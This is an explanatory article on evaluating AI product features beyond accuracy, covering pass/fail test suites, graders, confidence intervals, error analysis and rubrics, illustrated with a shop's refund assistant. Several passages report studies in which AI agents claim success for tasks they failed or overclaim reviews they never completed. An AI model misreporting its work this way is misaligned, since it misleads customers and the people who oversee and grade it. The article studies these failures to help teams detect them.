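# Evaluating the quality of AI features beyond accuracy: pass/fail suites, win rates, refusals and policy violations

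## Why is accuracy not enough for judging an AI feature?

An AI feature is the part of a product in which an AI model writes something for the user or acts on the user's behalf. Examples include a shop's support chat and a button in an email program that summarizes a long thread. Most AI features now run on large language models, which generate text and can operate other software through "tools", such as a function that looks up an order. People call a model an agent when it uses tools over several steps to do a job. To evaluate a feature, a team runs it on chosen inputs and grades the results to learn whether the feature works and whether the latest change improved it.

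The most familiar measure is accuracy, the share of outputs that match a known right answer. If a program sorts 100 emails into spam and not spam, and its labels match a person's on 93 of them, its accuracy is 93%. Accuracy takes little effort to measure, anyone can recompute it, and it suits arithmetic, multiple-choice exams and sorting. It also dominates published testing. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (public test sets for language models) and found that 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact match, while 40.7% used only exact match. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. The researchers worry about construct validity, which is whether a score is good evidence about what the tester cares about.

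Replies, summaries and advice rarely have a single right answer. A customer who asks when a refund will arrive could get hundreds of good replies, and an exact match against any list of answers would fail nearly all of them. A looser match, such as one based on shared words, can pass wrong replies, because "we can refund this order" and "we cannot refund this order" are almost the same string. Matching can go wrong even with numbers. Anthropic's January 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce published research results. One cause was that the grader expected "96.124991…" and rejected "96.12". The score rose to 95% after people fixed this and other faults and ran the model in less restrictive software.

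Accuracy also gives every error the same weight, whether the assistant misspells a customer's name or invents a right to a refund. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows what one wrong sentence can cost. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot correctly replied that the airline offered them and linked to the policy page. But it added that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, which the policy page ruled out. Moffatt bought two last-minute flights and never got the discount. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. Because the reply was partly right, averaging accuracy over its statements would still have given it a respectable score.

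A correct answer can also fail to help the user. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK short medical scenarios and asked them which conditions might be relevant and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Given the scenarios directly, three models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was worse than a control group using search engines and their own knowledge. Scoring only the models' answers could not have revealed this gap. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out part of what the model needed. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but people often failed to include it in their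 final answer. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may well ask better questions.

### Cases, trials and outcomes

Testing for more than a match requires some terms, most of which come from Anthropic's guide. A *case* is one test with a defined input and a stated condition for success (Anthropic calls it a task). A *trial* is one attempt by the feature at a case; teams often run several because a model's output varies from run to run. The *transcript*, or trace, is the full record of a trial, including the messages, the tool calls and what the tools returned. A *grader* is whatever determines whether a trial passed. An *evaluation suite* is a fixed collection of cases with their grading rules, and the *pass rate* is the share of trials, or of cases, that meet the condition for success.

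The guide distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. A flight-booking agent may finish with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. *User outcome* means what changes for the person, such as whether the passenger can board or the customer has the money back. A database record is usually as close as a test can get to that, but a refund can be on record and still go to a card that the customer has closed.

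An AI agent's account of what it did often doesn't match the record. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied transcripts from tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service that passes a trial only if the database ends up in the right state. In the retail section, agents from eight model families failed 895 of 4,029 trials. In 47% of those failures, or about one in ten of all retail conversations, the agent's last message claimed that the job was done. Advani calls this false success. Across the benchmark, it made up between 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, so the figure for any one feature could be far from the average, and newer models have since overtaken both. Advani classified the closing messages with an automatic search for phrases such as "has been processed", and a hand check of 200 messages agreed with the classification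 91.5% of the time.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. In most of these incomplete runs (59% to 96%, depending on the model), the agent's final report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files. A team that grades agents by their own reports will therefore credit them for work they didn't do.

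### Code, people and models as graders

A code grader is an ordinary program that checks a condition, such as whether a refund record exists and the amount is within the limit. It is fast, cheap to run, and gives the same result every time. However, it can reject valid answers that its programmer did not foresee, as it did with "96.12".

People can judge whether an explanation is clear or a tone suits an angry customer, and teams use their verdicts as the standard for checking other graders. But human reviewers are slow and expensive, and they get tired. According to Yan (2025) in *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, annotators can miss up to half of the defects after reviewing hundreds of samples.

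A *model judge* is an AI model that grades outputs against a *rubric*, a written set of criteria. It can grade thousands of free-text replies overnight, but its verdicts can vary between runs, and it has other faults, such as a tendency to favor confident wording.

Anthropic recommends grading with code where possible, with model judges where it isn't, and with people mainly to check the rest. One case can use several graders. In the guide's refund example, code checks that the ticket is closed and the refund processed, while a model judge decides whether the agent explained the resolution clearly. The 114 retail tasks in *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026), which cover requests such as returns, exchanges and cancellations, also require both that the shop's records end in the target state and that the agent has given the customer the information the task requires.

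### A shop's assistant and its 60 cases

Suppose an online shop has an assistant that answers customers' questions about refunds and billing, and can look up orders and issue refunds within the shop's policy. The team writes a suite of 60 cases, slightly more than the 20 to 50 that Anthropic suggests starting with.

Thirty are ordinary questions, such as how long a refund takes or why a statement shows two charges. Ten are *critical cases*, where a single failure, such as confirming a refund that the assistant never issued, would be serious enough to block a release. Ten are requests that the assistant should decline, such as one for another customer's billing address. The last ten are similar requests that the assistant should answer, such as a customer asking which billing address the shop has for their own account.

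Published tests include similar cases. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes six tasks set at an online retailer's help desk. In one, a user asks the agent to give a customer a goodwill credit and send confirmation. The agent has no tool for granting credits, so a reply that confirms one is wrong. Another involves two customer accounts that look alike. In a third, the company instructs the agent not to tell customers about a denied refund and to say that the finance department has the request, although nobody sent it there, so an agent that obeys gives the wrong reply. In both the credit and refund tasks, a polished reply could be false, and a grader who saw only the reply could not tell.

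Four measures cover different parts of what the shop needs to know.

| Measure | Question about the assistant | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Critical-case pass rate | Does it avoid the failures that should stop a release? | The 10 critical cases |
| Win rate | Do graders prefer the new version's replies to the old version's? | Both versions' replies to the same cases, chiefly the 30 ordinary questions |
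| Refusal correctness | Does it decline what it should, and answer what it should? | The 10 requests to decline and the 10 that resemble them |
| Policy-violation rate | How often does it break a written rule, such as the limit on refunds? | All 60 cases and, after release, real conversations |

A single average over the suite would hide most of the differences between failures. An assistant that passes 54 of 60 cases has a 90% pass rate whether it fails the other six by giving clumsy explanations or by offering refunds that do not exist.

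### How sure is a pass rate?

Suppose the assistant passes 24 of the 30 ordinary questions, a pass rate of 80%. Thirty other questions of the same sort would have given a somewhat different rate. The shop wants to know the pass rate over all such questions. A 95% confidence interval is a range for that rate, calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true rate in 95% of repeated samples.

The textbook method, the Wald interval, takes the observed rate *p* from *n* cases and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 24 of 30, that gives 65.7% to 94.3%. The method is unreliable for small suites, and it fails completely when every case passes or every case fails. An assistant that passed 30 of 30 would get an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of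 thousands of small evaluations with known true rates. Even with 100 cases, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

The Wilson interval did much better in those simulations, and Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, had already recommended it as one of two good choices for small samples. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes it for the success rates of AI agents, in this form:

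$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}} \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}$$

Here *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 30, the left-hand part of the formula, which is the centre of the interval, is 0.766, and the part after the ± sign is 0.139, so the interval runs from about 63% to 90%. The centre is below 80% because the formula moves the estimate towards one half, roughly like adding two passes and two failures to the team's results (26 of 34 is 76.5%). This keeps the interval realistic when the pass rate is near 0% or 100%. For example, 30 passes out of 30 give an interval of 88.6% to 100%. In Python, SciPy's `binomtest(24, 30).proportion_ci(method="wilson")` returns the interval for 24 passes out of 30.

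The range from 63% to 90% is so wide that, if the shop had set a target of 75%, a score of 80% would not show that the assistant had reached it. The range is also optimistic, because the formula assumes that the cases are independent of one another and typical of what customers ask. Six rewordings of one question provide less information than six different questions, and repeating the same 30 cases does not add new ones. Where cases differ a lot in difficulty, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) shows how a fuller statistical model can estimate the difficulty of each one. Only 16% of the benchmarks in the review of 445 used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

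### When the grader makes mistakes

So far we have assumed that every verdict is correct. But a grader can pass a bad reply or fail a good one, and these errors have different consequences. Suppose the shop's staff carefully grade 100 replies, a model judge grades the same 100, and we treat the staff's verdicts as the truth.

| | Judge passes the reply | Judge fails the reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
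| Truly good | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Truly bad | 6 | 14 | 20 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of truly good outputs that the judge passes, here 72 of 80, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of truly bad outputs that it fails, here 14 of 20, or 70%. When sensitivity is low, the team wastes time on replies that had nothing wrong with them, and when specificity is low, bad replies reach customers. The names depend on which label counts as "positive", and usage varies, so it is worth checking. Yan, for example, advises teams to prioritize recall on the "fail" class, which the table lists as specificity.

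The judge's accuracy, meaning how often it agrees with the staff, is 86%, but this is misleading because a judge that passed every reply without reading it would score 80%. Accuracy also depends on the mix of good and bad replies. If the assistant improved until 95 replies in 100 were good, and the judge still passed 90% of good replies and failed 70% of bad ones, it would agree with the staff on about 89. A judge that passed everything would agree on 95. Sensitivity and specificity don't change with the mix, as long as the good and bad replies stay similar in kind.

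Both are proportions, so the Wilson interval applies to them too, but *n* is now the number of truly good or truly bad outputs, not the size of the whole set. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that finds 88% of 30 positive examples. The Wilson interval runs from 71.9% to 95.5%, while the textbook interval reaches 99.6%. With only 20 bad replies, the shop gets an interval for specificity of 48% to 85%, so it cannot yet tell whether the judge catches half of the bad replies or most of them.

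## How do you find out which failures matter to users?

A suite with a reliable grader is of little use if its cases test the wrong things. Many teams start with ready-made measures such as "groundedness" (whether an answer is based on the documents the feature looked up) and then don't know what to do with the scores. In *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues report interviews with 19 people who build products on language models. Seventeen had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. One asked, "If we get a groundedness score of 0.5, what do we do?" That person's colleagues would not say whether a bad score could get the product withdrawn.

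In error analysis, people read what the feature did and write down what went wrong before they decide what to measure. Its best-known teachers are Hamel Husain, a consultant, and Shreya Shankar, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley.

### Reading, sorting and counting

Husain and Shankar (2025) describe four steps in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*. The team first collects a varied set of transcripts. Someone who knows the subject and the users then reads each one and writes a free-form comment on anything that went wrong. Next, the team sorts the comments into named failure types and counts each type. Finally, it keeps reading until new transcripts no longer add or change failure types. The method comes from qualitative research, where the commenting step is called "open coding", the sorting step "axial coding" and the stopping point "saturation".

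At the shop, the reader might be the manager of the refunds desk. A typical comment would be "Says the refund is on its way but gives no date; customer asks again two days later", with the verdict "fail". Husain and Shankar's longer guide, *AI Evals*, recommends pass or fail rather than a score from 1 to 5, because reviewers disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4 and often choose the middle to avoid a decision. The reader describes the problem and leaves its cause for later. They should also record problems that are not the model's fault. If the assistant cannot give a tracking link because nobody built that function, the reader still records a failure for the engineers to fix.

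When a transcript contains several failures, beginners can choose to record only the first, since an early mistake often causes the later ones. This saves time but can hide the worst failure. For example, if the assistant picks the wrong order and then confirms a refund that it never issued, the reviewer records only the wrong order. Failures serious enough to block a release are worth recording wherever they occur.

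An AI model can suggest groupings and search the remaining transcripts for similar failures. Husain and Shankar want a person to annotate at least 30 transcripts first, because early suggestions can bias the reader. For instance, a model might group complaints about "lag" under general performance issues, and the team would miss the repeated complaints about slow replies. Participants in *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (2025), a study of language models in qualitative research, also warned that people who skip the manual reading never become familiar with their data.

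The evidence for error analysis as a whole is mostly consulting experience. Husain (2025), in *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*, draws on work with more than 30 companies. His main example is Nurture Boss, which makes an AI assistant for the apartment industry. The team annotated dozens of conversations and found that three types of failure caused over 60% of the problems: poor conversation flow, failure to hand over to a person, and trouble with rescheduling. The assistant got dates right only 33% of the time when people wrote things like "two weeks from now". After the team wrote tests for this and worked on the failures, the rate rose to 95%.

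That is a large gain, but it comes from one company, as reported by its consultant, and there was no similar team using a different method to compare it with. It also doesn't show whether more people managed to view an apartment. Husain and Shankar sell a course on the method, and they preface *AI Evals* with a warning that it contains "sharp opinions about what works in most cases". Researchers have run more controlled studies of some parts of the process, such as simulated customers and how consistent reviewers are, but those studies did not test whether teams that do error analysis build better products than teams that don't.

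### Which transcripts to read, and how many

The baseline is a random sample of conversations. Every conversation has the same chance of selection, so the share of failures in the sample estimates the share in all conversations. The team can also select conversations where failures are likely, such as those with a thumbs-down, an unusual length or several retries. Another option is to use software to group similar conversations and read a few from each group.

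Every way of targeting transcripts for review misses some failures. Customer feedback leaves out problems that nobody reports, and a customer who wrongly believes a refund is coming may well leave a thumbs-up. Software that flags likely failures mostly catches types that are already known. *AI Evals* therefore advises including some randomly chosen transcripts in every batch.

Counts from the two kinds of sample have to stay separate. Suppose the shop reads 100 random conversations and 40 from customers who wrote again within a week, and finds false refund confirmations in two of the 100 and six of the 40. The second rate, 15%, applies only to customers who came back. The estimate for all customers is 2%, with a Wilson interval from 0.6% to 7%.

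Husain and Shankar suggest a pool of about 100 varied transcripts, and more for as long as the team is still learning. But a pool of that size can easily miss rare failures. If a failure occurs in a share *r* of conversations, the chance that *n* random transcripts contain no example of it is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With 100 transcripts, that chance is about 5% for a failure that occurs in 3% of conversations, and 37% for one that occurs in 1%.

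Stricter stopping rules can also miss rare types of failure. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), a study of the errors models make when given text as an image, treated 50 consecutive errors without a new type as saturation. A type that made up 2% of errors would have about a 36% chance of not appearing in any given run of 50. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), frequent themes settled within 20 to 30 participants, while more scattered ones required all 99 transcripts.

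Saturation is good evidence that a team has found the common failures, but weak evidence that it has found the rare ones. To find those, the shop needs to search for them specifically and think about what could go badly wrong with customers' money. One person van der Maden and colleagues interviewed does this with a method from safety engineering. The team lists the events it wants to prevent, works out what could lead to them, and turns each hazard into a requirement with its own test.

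### Before launch

A feature that nobody has used has no transcripts, so the shop can use the emails customers sent to its human staff, which show what people ask and how they phrase it. Anthropic also suggests starting from the checks developers already do by hand before each release.

A team can invent inputs to fill the gaps. Simply asking a model for test questions tends to produce generic, repetitive ones, so *AI Evals* recommends first choosing a few dimensions along which real requests vary. For the shop, these could be the issue (late refund, double charge), the customer's mood, and what the records show (refund issued, refund failed). The team writes about 20 combinations by hand, such as "late refund, angry, refund failed". A model then adds more combinations and, in a separate step, turns each one into a customer's message. The team sends these messages to the real assistant and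 reads the transcripts as usual.

The test data has to match the scenario being tested. When Husain worked on an assistant for estate agents, the team kept a database of listings chosen to trigger particular situations, such as a search with no results. The shop would likewise need a test account with a failed refund. Husain also advises using the model to write the users' messages but not the expected answers, because the tests would otherwise contain the model's mistakes.

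Invented inputs cannot show how common a failure is, because the team chose the mix. When a model plays the customer for a whole conversation, it is often easier to serve than a real one. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), customer-service agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers volunteered their name, email address and order number at once, and stayed patient when the agent made mistakes.

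The error can go in either direction, so a team cannot correct for it by subtracting a few points. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in four countries on retail support tasks. Simulation made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks but worse on hard ones, and success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations were least faithful for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) reported more favourable results for online shopping, where simulated shoppers resembled real ones in task completion and length of dialogue but failed to reproduce people's emotional and critical reactions. Simulated customers can therefore help the shop find functions that don't work before launch, but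 their success rate is a poor forecast, and they are unlikely to reveal which replies annoy people.

### From a failure to its effect on the customer

To help identify which types of failure matter, the team can write down, for each type, the user outcome at stake, an observable sign of that outcome, and the property of the output that it thinks is responsible. For the reply that promises a refund without a date, the outcome is that the customer gets the money back without having to follow up. The sign is a refund on record and no second message about it within a week. The property is that the reply states the refund amount and the date by which it should arrive.

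The link between a property of the assistant's answers and an outcome for users is a guess. Customers may write again because their bank is slow, whatever the assistant told them, and only later data can show whether better scores go with better outcomes. Writing the guess down lets the team check it and gives them something definite to turn into a pass/fail test.

Anthropic's guide describes how Descript built evaluations for its video-editing agent around three dimensions of a successful edit: don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well. Users would recognize all three. In the shop, breaking things would include refunding the wrong order. If a customer asks for a refund, an assistant that recites the returns policy hasn't done what the customer asked, and one that issues the refund without giving a date hasn't done it well. Descript's product team defined the detailed criteria.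 People graded the results at first, and model judges later took over, with periodic checks by people.

Suppose 20 of the shop's 100 random conversations and 25 of its 40 targeted ones fail. The table lists each failed conversation once, under its most serious failure.

| Failure type | Random 100 | Targeted 40 | Severity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises a refund but gives no date | 8 | 9 | Medium: customers have to ask again | Fix the prompt |
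| Asks for an order number already given | 5 | 4 | Low: wastes a minute | Fix the prompt |
| Applies the usual return window to sale items | 3 | 5 | High: customers rely on a right they don't have | Write a test |
| Confirms a refund that it never issued | 2 | 6 | Critical: customers stop chasing money they are owed | Write a test |
| Buries the answer under apologies | 2 | 1 | Low: no known effect on any outcome | Only monitor |

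The false confirmation is tied for the least common failure in the random sample, but it gets a test because the harm is serious and a program can easily check the refund record. The missing date is the most common failure, but nobody had told the assistant to give one, so adding a sentence to the prompt may fix it. *AI Evals* advises fixing such gaps before building tests for them, and saving model judges for failures that persist, because each judge needs at least 100 labelled examples and regular upkeep. The difference between the counts of eight and five in the first two rows could easily be chance, since the Wilson intervals are 4% to 15% and 2% to 11%.

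You can know the type of failure and still not know how to fix it. A wrong answer about sale items could come from the prompt, the search that finds the policy page, the model, or a combination of these, and the people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed often could not tell which. The shop may have to change one part at a time and rerun the same cases.

### One expert or several?

For most small and medium-sized companies, *AI Evals* recommends that a single expert in the subject decide what counts as a failure. Husain and Shankar call this person a "benevolent dictator". The expert listens to colleagues but has the final say, which keeps the standard consistent and avoids long arguments over individual replies. Larger companies, or those that serve several cultures, may need more reviewers. These reviewers should grade the same transcripts independently, discuss their disagreements,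 rewrite any unclear rules and regrade the affected examples.

The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of transcripts on which two people agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says "pass". Suppose two of the shop's staff agree on 82 of 100 replies, and one passes 80 while the other passes 78. Chance alone would give 0.80 × 0.78 + 0.20 × 0.22, or 66.8%, so kappa is 0.46. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the agreement here is weaker than 82% suggests.

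A suite that relies on a single expert will omit whatever that expert overlooks. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked ten experts (dietitians and mathematics teachers) and ten people who had used such services to write criteria for AI answers. The experts set precise professional requirements, such as limits on added sugar, while the lay users cared more about plain language, layout and whether they could afford the food. At the shop, a refunds manager who knows the policy by heart may never notice that "original payment method" confuses customers. One team interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues saw nothing wrong with its chatbot's tone until a young Black woman told them it seemed patronizing.

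However, adding reviewers does not always make the standard clearer. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) kept disagreeing even when the task became simpler, and they sometimes gave different reasons for the same score. For the shop, it seems sensible to let the refunds manager decide. But one person's verdicts can be consistent and still be wrong about what customers need, so it would help to have a colleague independently grade perhaps 30 of the same transcripts and to ask a few customers what they found confusing.

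### Criteria that change during grading

Even a single reviewer's standard can change. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this problem "criteria drift". They watched nine developers use EvalGen, a tool that proposes criteria and graders, on a task in which a model picked out names from 100 tweets. The developers needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also discovered their criteria by grading. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to pass outputs in which most items were proper nouns.

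The study included only nine experienced developers, most working on the same task, for about an hour each. It could not show whether criteria settle with more time, though the researchers suspected that they don't. Later studies found similar behaviour. In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024), 15 people revised their criteria as they evaluated outputs, some making them narrower and others broader. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), Chopra, Shankar and colleagues saw 12 practitioners discover criteria gradually while reading model outputs, but that team included several researchers from the 2024 study.

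Szymanski and colleagues tested the idea more directly by collecting criteria before and after people read the AI's answers. Reading the answers revealed missing rules; one dietitian, for instance, ruled out the paleo diet only after an answer recommended it. But the criteria from experts, lay users and five AI models also began to include features that the answers happened to have, such as bullet points and encouragement. Reading outputs can therefore help reviewers notice missing criteria, and can also lead them to treat the model's habits as the standard. Everyone in the study saw the answers, so some of the new criteria may have come from having more time to think.

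Some apparent drift may just be inconsistency. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The reliability of the ratings was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone repeated their first score. Yet the average rose by only 0.44 points out of 10, which could be chance, and the weight researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity hardly changed. Research ideas are probably harder to judge than replies about refunds, so the shop's manager may rate more consistently.

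Drift and inconsistency need to be handled differently. If the manager changes a rule, someone has to regrade the earlier transcripts, or the pass rate will mix two standards. A colleague can detect inconsistency by slipping a few old transcripts into each new batch and comparing the new verdicts with the old ones.

*AI Evals* advises against writing a detailed rubric before reading outputs, because reviewers who work through a checklist overlook problems that are not on it. But the convergence that Szymanski and colleagues found is a reason to set at least the most important rules in advance. The shop can decide beforehand that the assistant must never confirm a refund that does not exist, and decide later how long an apology should be.

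New products, policies and models bring new failures, so teams need to keep reading transcripts. Husain and Shankar suggest reviewing at least 100 fresh transcripts every two to four weeks, and 10 to 20 unusual ones each week between those reviews. A mature feature may need a full review only once a month, plus one after any incident or surge in complaints.

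## How do you write a pass/fail test for something subjective?

Suppose the shop's owner wants the assistant to be "helpful and polite". Two people can still disagree about whether a particular reply meets that goal. Anthropic considers a test case good if two experts in the subject, working separately, would reach the same verdict. To meet that standard, the team has to replace the goal with narrow questions that a grader can answer from the reply or the shop's records.

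The comments staff write while reading transcripts are the best source for these questions. In an earlier guide, hamel.dev's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, Husain asks an expert to pass or fail each reply and write a critique detailed enough for a new employee to understand. The verdict alone is not enough. In one of the guide's examples, an assistant cancels a flight as requested and passes, although the expert calls its failure to ask for confirmation a "critical oversight". In another, an assistant tells a customer whose password doesn't work to click "Forgot Password", and fails partly for ignoring the customer's frustration. A second expert could easily reverse both verdicts, but both experts would probably agree on whether the assistant asked for confirmation before it cancelled the flight, so that question can become a test.

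When staff at the shop call a reply "unhelpful", they mostly mean that the assistant promised a refund without giving a date. They use "impolite" for stock apologies, such as "sorry for any inconvenience", to people whose goods arrived broken. Both complaints are specific enough to test.

### One complete case

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Input | "The kettle from order 4127 arrived broken and I've sent it back. Can I have my money?" |
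| Starting state | It is Monday 2 March. The customer is logged in. Order 4127 is one kettle, $40, paid by card. The warehouse received the return on Friday. There is no refund on record. |
| Policy in the assistant's instructions | Refund broken goods in full to the original card once they are back. Tell the customer the latest arrival date, which is five working days after the refund. |
| Reference reply | "I'm sorry the kettle arrived broken. I've refunded $40 to your card, and you should have it by Monday 9 March." |
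| Database check | Order 4127 now has exactly one refund, of $40, to the original card. No other order has changed. |
| Judge question 1 | Does the reply give 9 March as the latest date for the money to arrive? ("Within five working days" also passes.) |
| Judge question 2 | Does the reply acknowledge that the kettle arrived broken? ("Sorry about the broken kettle" passes. "Sorry for any inconvenience" fails.) |

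A trial passes if the database check succeeds and the answer to both questions is yes. The check requires exactly one refund because an assistant that pays twice has also failed. It does not require the assistant to call its tools in a particular order. Anthropic found that tests with that requirement break too easily, because agents often find valid approaches that the test's designer did not foresee.

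The test case includes the policy because an assistant should not fail for breaking a rule it was never given. Anthropic describes this problem in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests look in one particular folder, a capable agent can follow the instructions and still fail.

The reference reply and a correct refund record together form a *reference solution*, a known good result that should pass every grader. If it fails, the graders are faulty or the case is impossible. The team should also run the graders on results that ought to fail. For checks written in code, *AI Evals* recommends at least one passing and one failing example for every condition. The most useful failing example here is the same courteous reply with no refund on record.

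*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) gives helpful rules for wording the questions. It splits any criterion that joins conditions with "and", because a reply that meets only one of them has no clear verdict. It also avoids penalizing one error under two criteria. Each criterion has to contain the facts the judge needs, because the judge works only from the criterion and the reply. That is why the shop's first question names 9 March instead of leaving the judge to count working days. Anthropic also recommends sending each question to the judge separately and letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide.

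If the refunds manager passes "you'll have it early next week" and a colleague fails it, they decide which verdict is right and add the phrase to the question as an example.

Some evidence suggests that narrow questions help. In *RubricsTree* (2026), a study of AI health assistants, a grader using small yes-or-no questions agreed with medical experts much better than one that scored answers against general principles (a kappa of 0.79 versus 0.43). But the yes-or-no questions were also organized in a tree, so the gain may not come from the format alone.

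It also matters who writes the questions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric research, reports an experiment in which replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones improved judges' accuracy by 27% on average. The model-written rubrics mostly covered surface features such as format and length, and often left out whether a task was feasible or safe. A model asked to write the shop's rubric might well write a question about friendly tone but none about the refund record.

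### Pass or fail, or a score from 1 to 5?

Husain and Shankar prefer pass or fail partly because reviewers disagree about the middle of a scale. A verdict is also easier to act on, since a team can fix the replies that failed but may not know what to do about an average of 3.4. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models, describes a similar experience. The developers tried to define five levels for certain criteria, but the distinctions were too fine even for experts to apply accurately, so they used two.

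The main argument against pass/fail tests is that they discard information. Clinical trials often reduce a measurement such as weight loss to "responded" or "did not respond". If the cut-off is 5%, someone who loses 5.1% of their weight counts the same as someone who loses 20%. Snapinn and Jiang (2007), in *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect*, calculated how many more people a trial needs as a result. They assumed that results follow a bell curve and that the treatment shifts the average by 0.2 standard deviations. To have a 90% chance of detecting that shift, a trial needs 526 people in each group if it compares averages, and 827 if it compares response rates with the best possible cut-off. If the cut-off is so high that only 2% or 3% of people respond, it needs 4,053.

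*AI Evals* states the opposite, that 1-to-5 ratings need larger samples to detect a difference. If reviewers reached their pass/fail verdicts by splitting 1-to-5 scores at a cutoff, Snapinn and Jiang would usually be right, since they find the same loss for scales with a few ordered steps. Husain and Shankar's advice depends on people judging more carefully and consistently when they must choose pass or fail.

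The evidence for that is mixed. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which people rated computer-written text more consistently on fine scales than on coarse or two-level ones. In the paper's own experiment, 12 graduate students and six AI models rated 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The students' average scores were closest to the models' on the 0–5 scale and furthest on the 0–10 scale. The experiment did not test pass/fail grading, so it cannot settle the question.

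A pass/fail scale doesn't make a lenient judge strict, either. *QEDBENCH* (2026) tested model judges on university-level mathematical proofs. Even when given strict pass/fail instructions, the lenient judges accepted many proofs that human experts rejected. Some wrote critiques identifying serious flaws in a proof but passed it anyway.

Snapinn and Jiang accept a cut-off where crossing it has real consequences, such as admission to hospital. That is a good guide for the shop too. Whether the refund exists is a yes-or-no question, but an explanation can be more or less clear, so any cut-off for clarity will be somewhat arbitrary.

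A team can also keep the underlying measurement when it uses a cut-off. *Analysis of responder-based endpoints* (Wason, McMenamin and Dodd, 2020) describes a statistical method for trials that keeps the definition of a responder but uses the measurement behind it. This increases statistical power by as much as adding more than 30% to the sample would. If a case at the shop passes when the customer gets a refund within five messages, the team should record the number of messages as well as the pass/fail result.

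### Does partial credit contradict pass or fail?

Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts, so that a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund scores higher than one that fails at the first step. The yes-or-no checks in *AI Evals* have a similar effect. A team can check a reply for five expected facts separately and report that it contained four, instead of rating its factual accuracy from 1 to 5.

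The two sources agree that a team should record progress on the parts of a task, but they differ more on how to combine the results. *AI Evals* favours a "pass-all" rate, which counts an example only if it passes every check, while Anthropic also allows weighted scores that must reach a threshold.

Suppose ten refund cases each have four checks: the assistant finds the order, verifies the customer, works out the amount and issues the refund. The old version passes every check in six cases and none of the checks in the other four cases. The new version passes every check in the same six cases, and in the other four it does everything except issue the refund.

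| Version | Checks passed | Cases with every check passed |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 24 of 40 (60%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| New | 36 of 40 (90%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

The first column is useful to the engineers because it shows that only one step remains to be fixed. But four customers in ten still have no refund, so a manager who saw only the 90% would think the service was much better than it is. The shop can use the first column during development and the second to describe what customers get.

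### Weighted rubrics: the example of HealthBench

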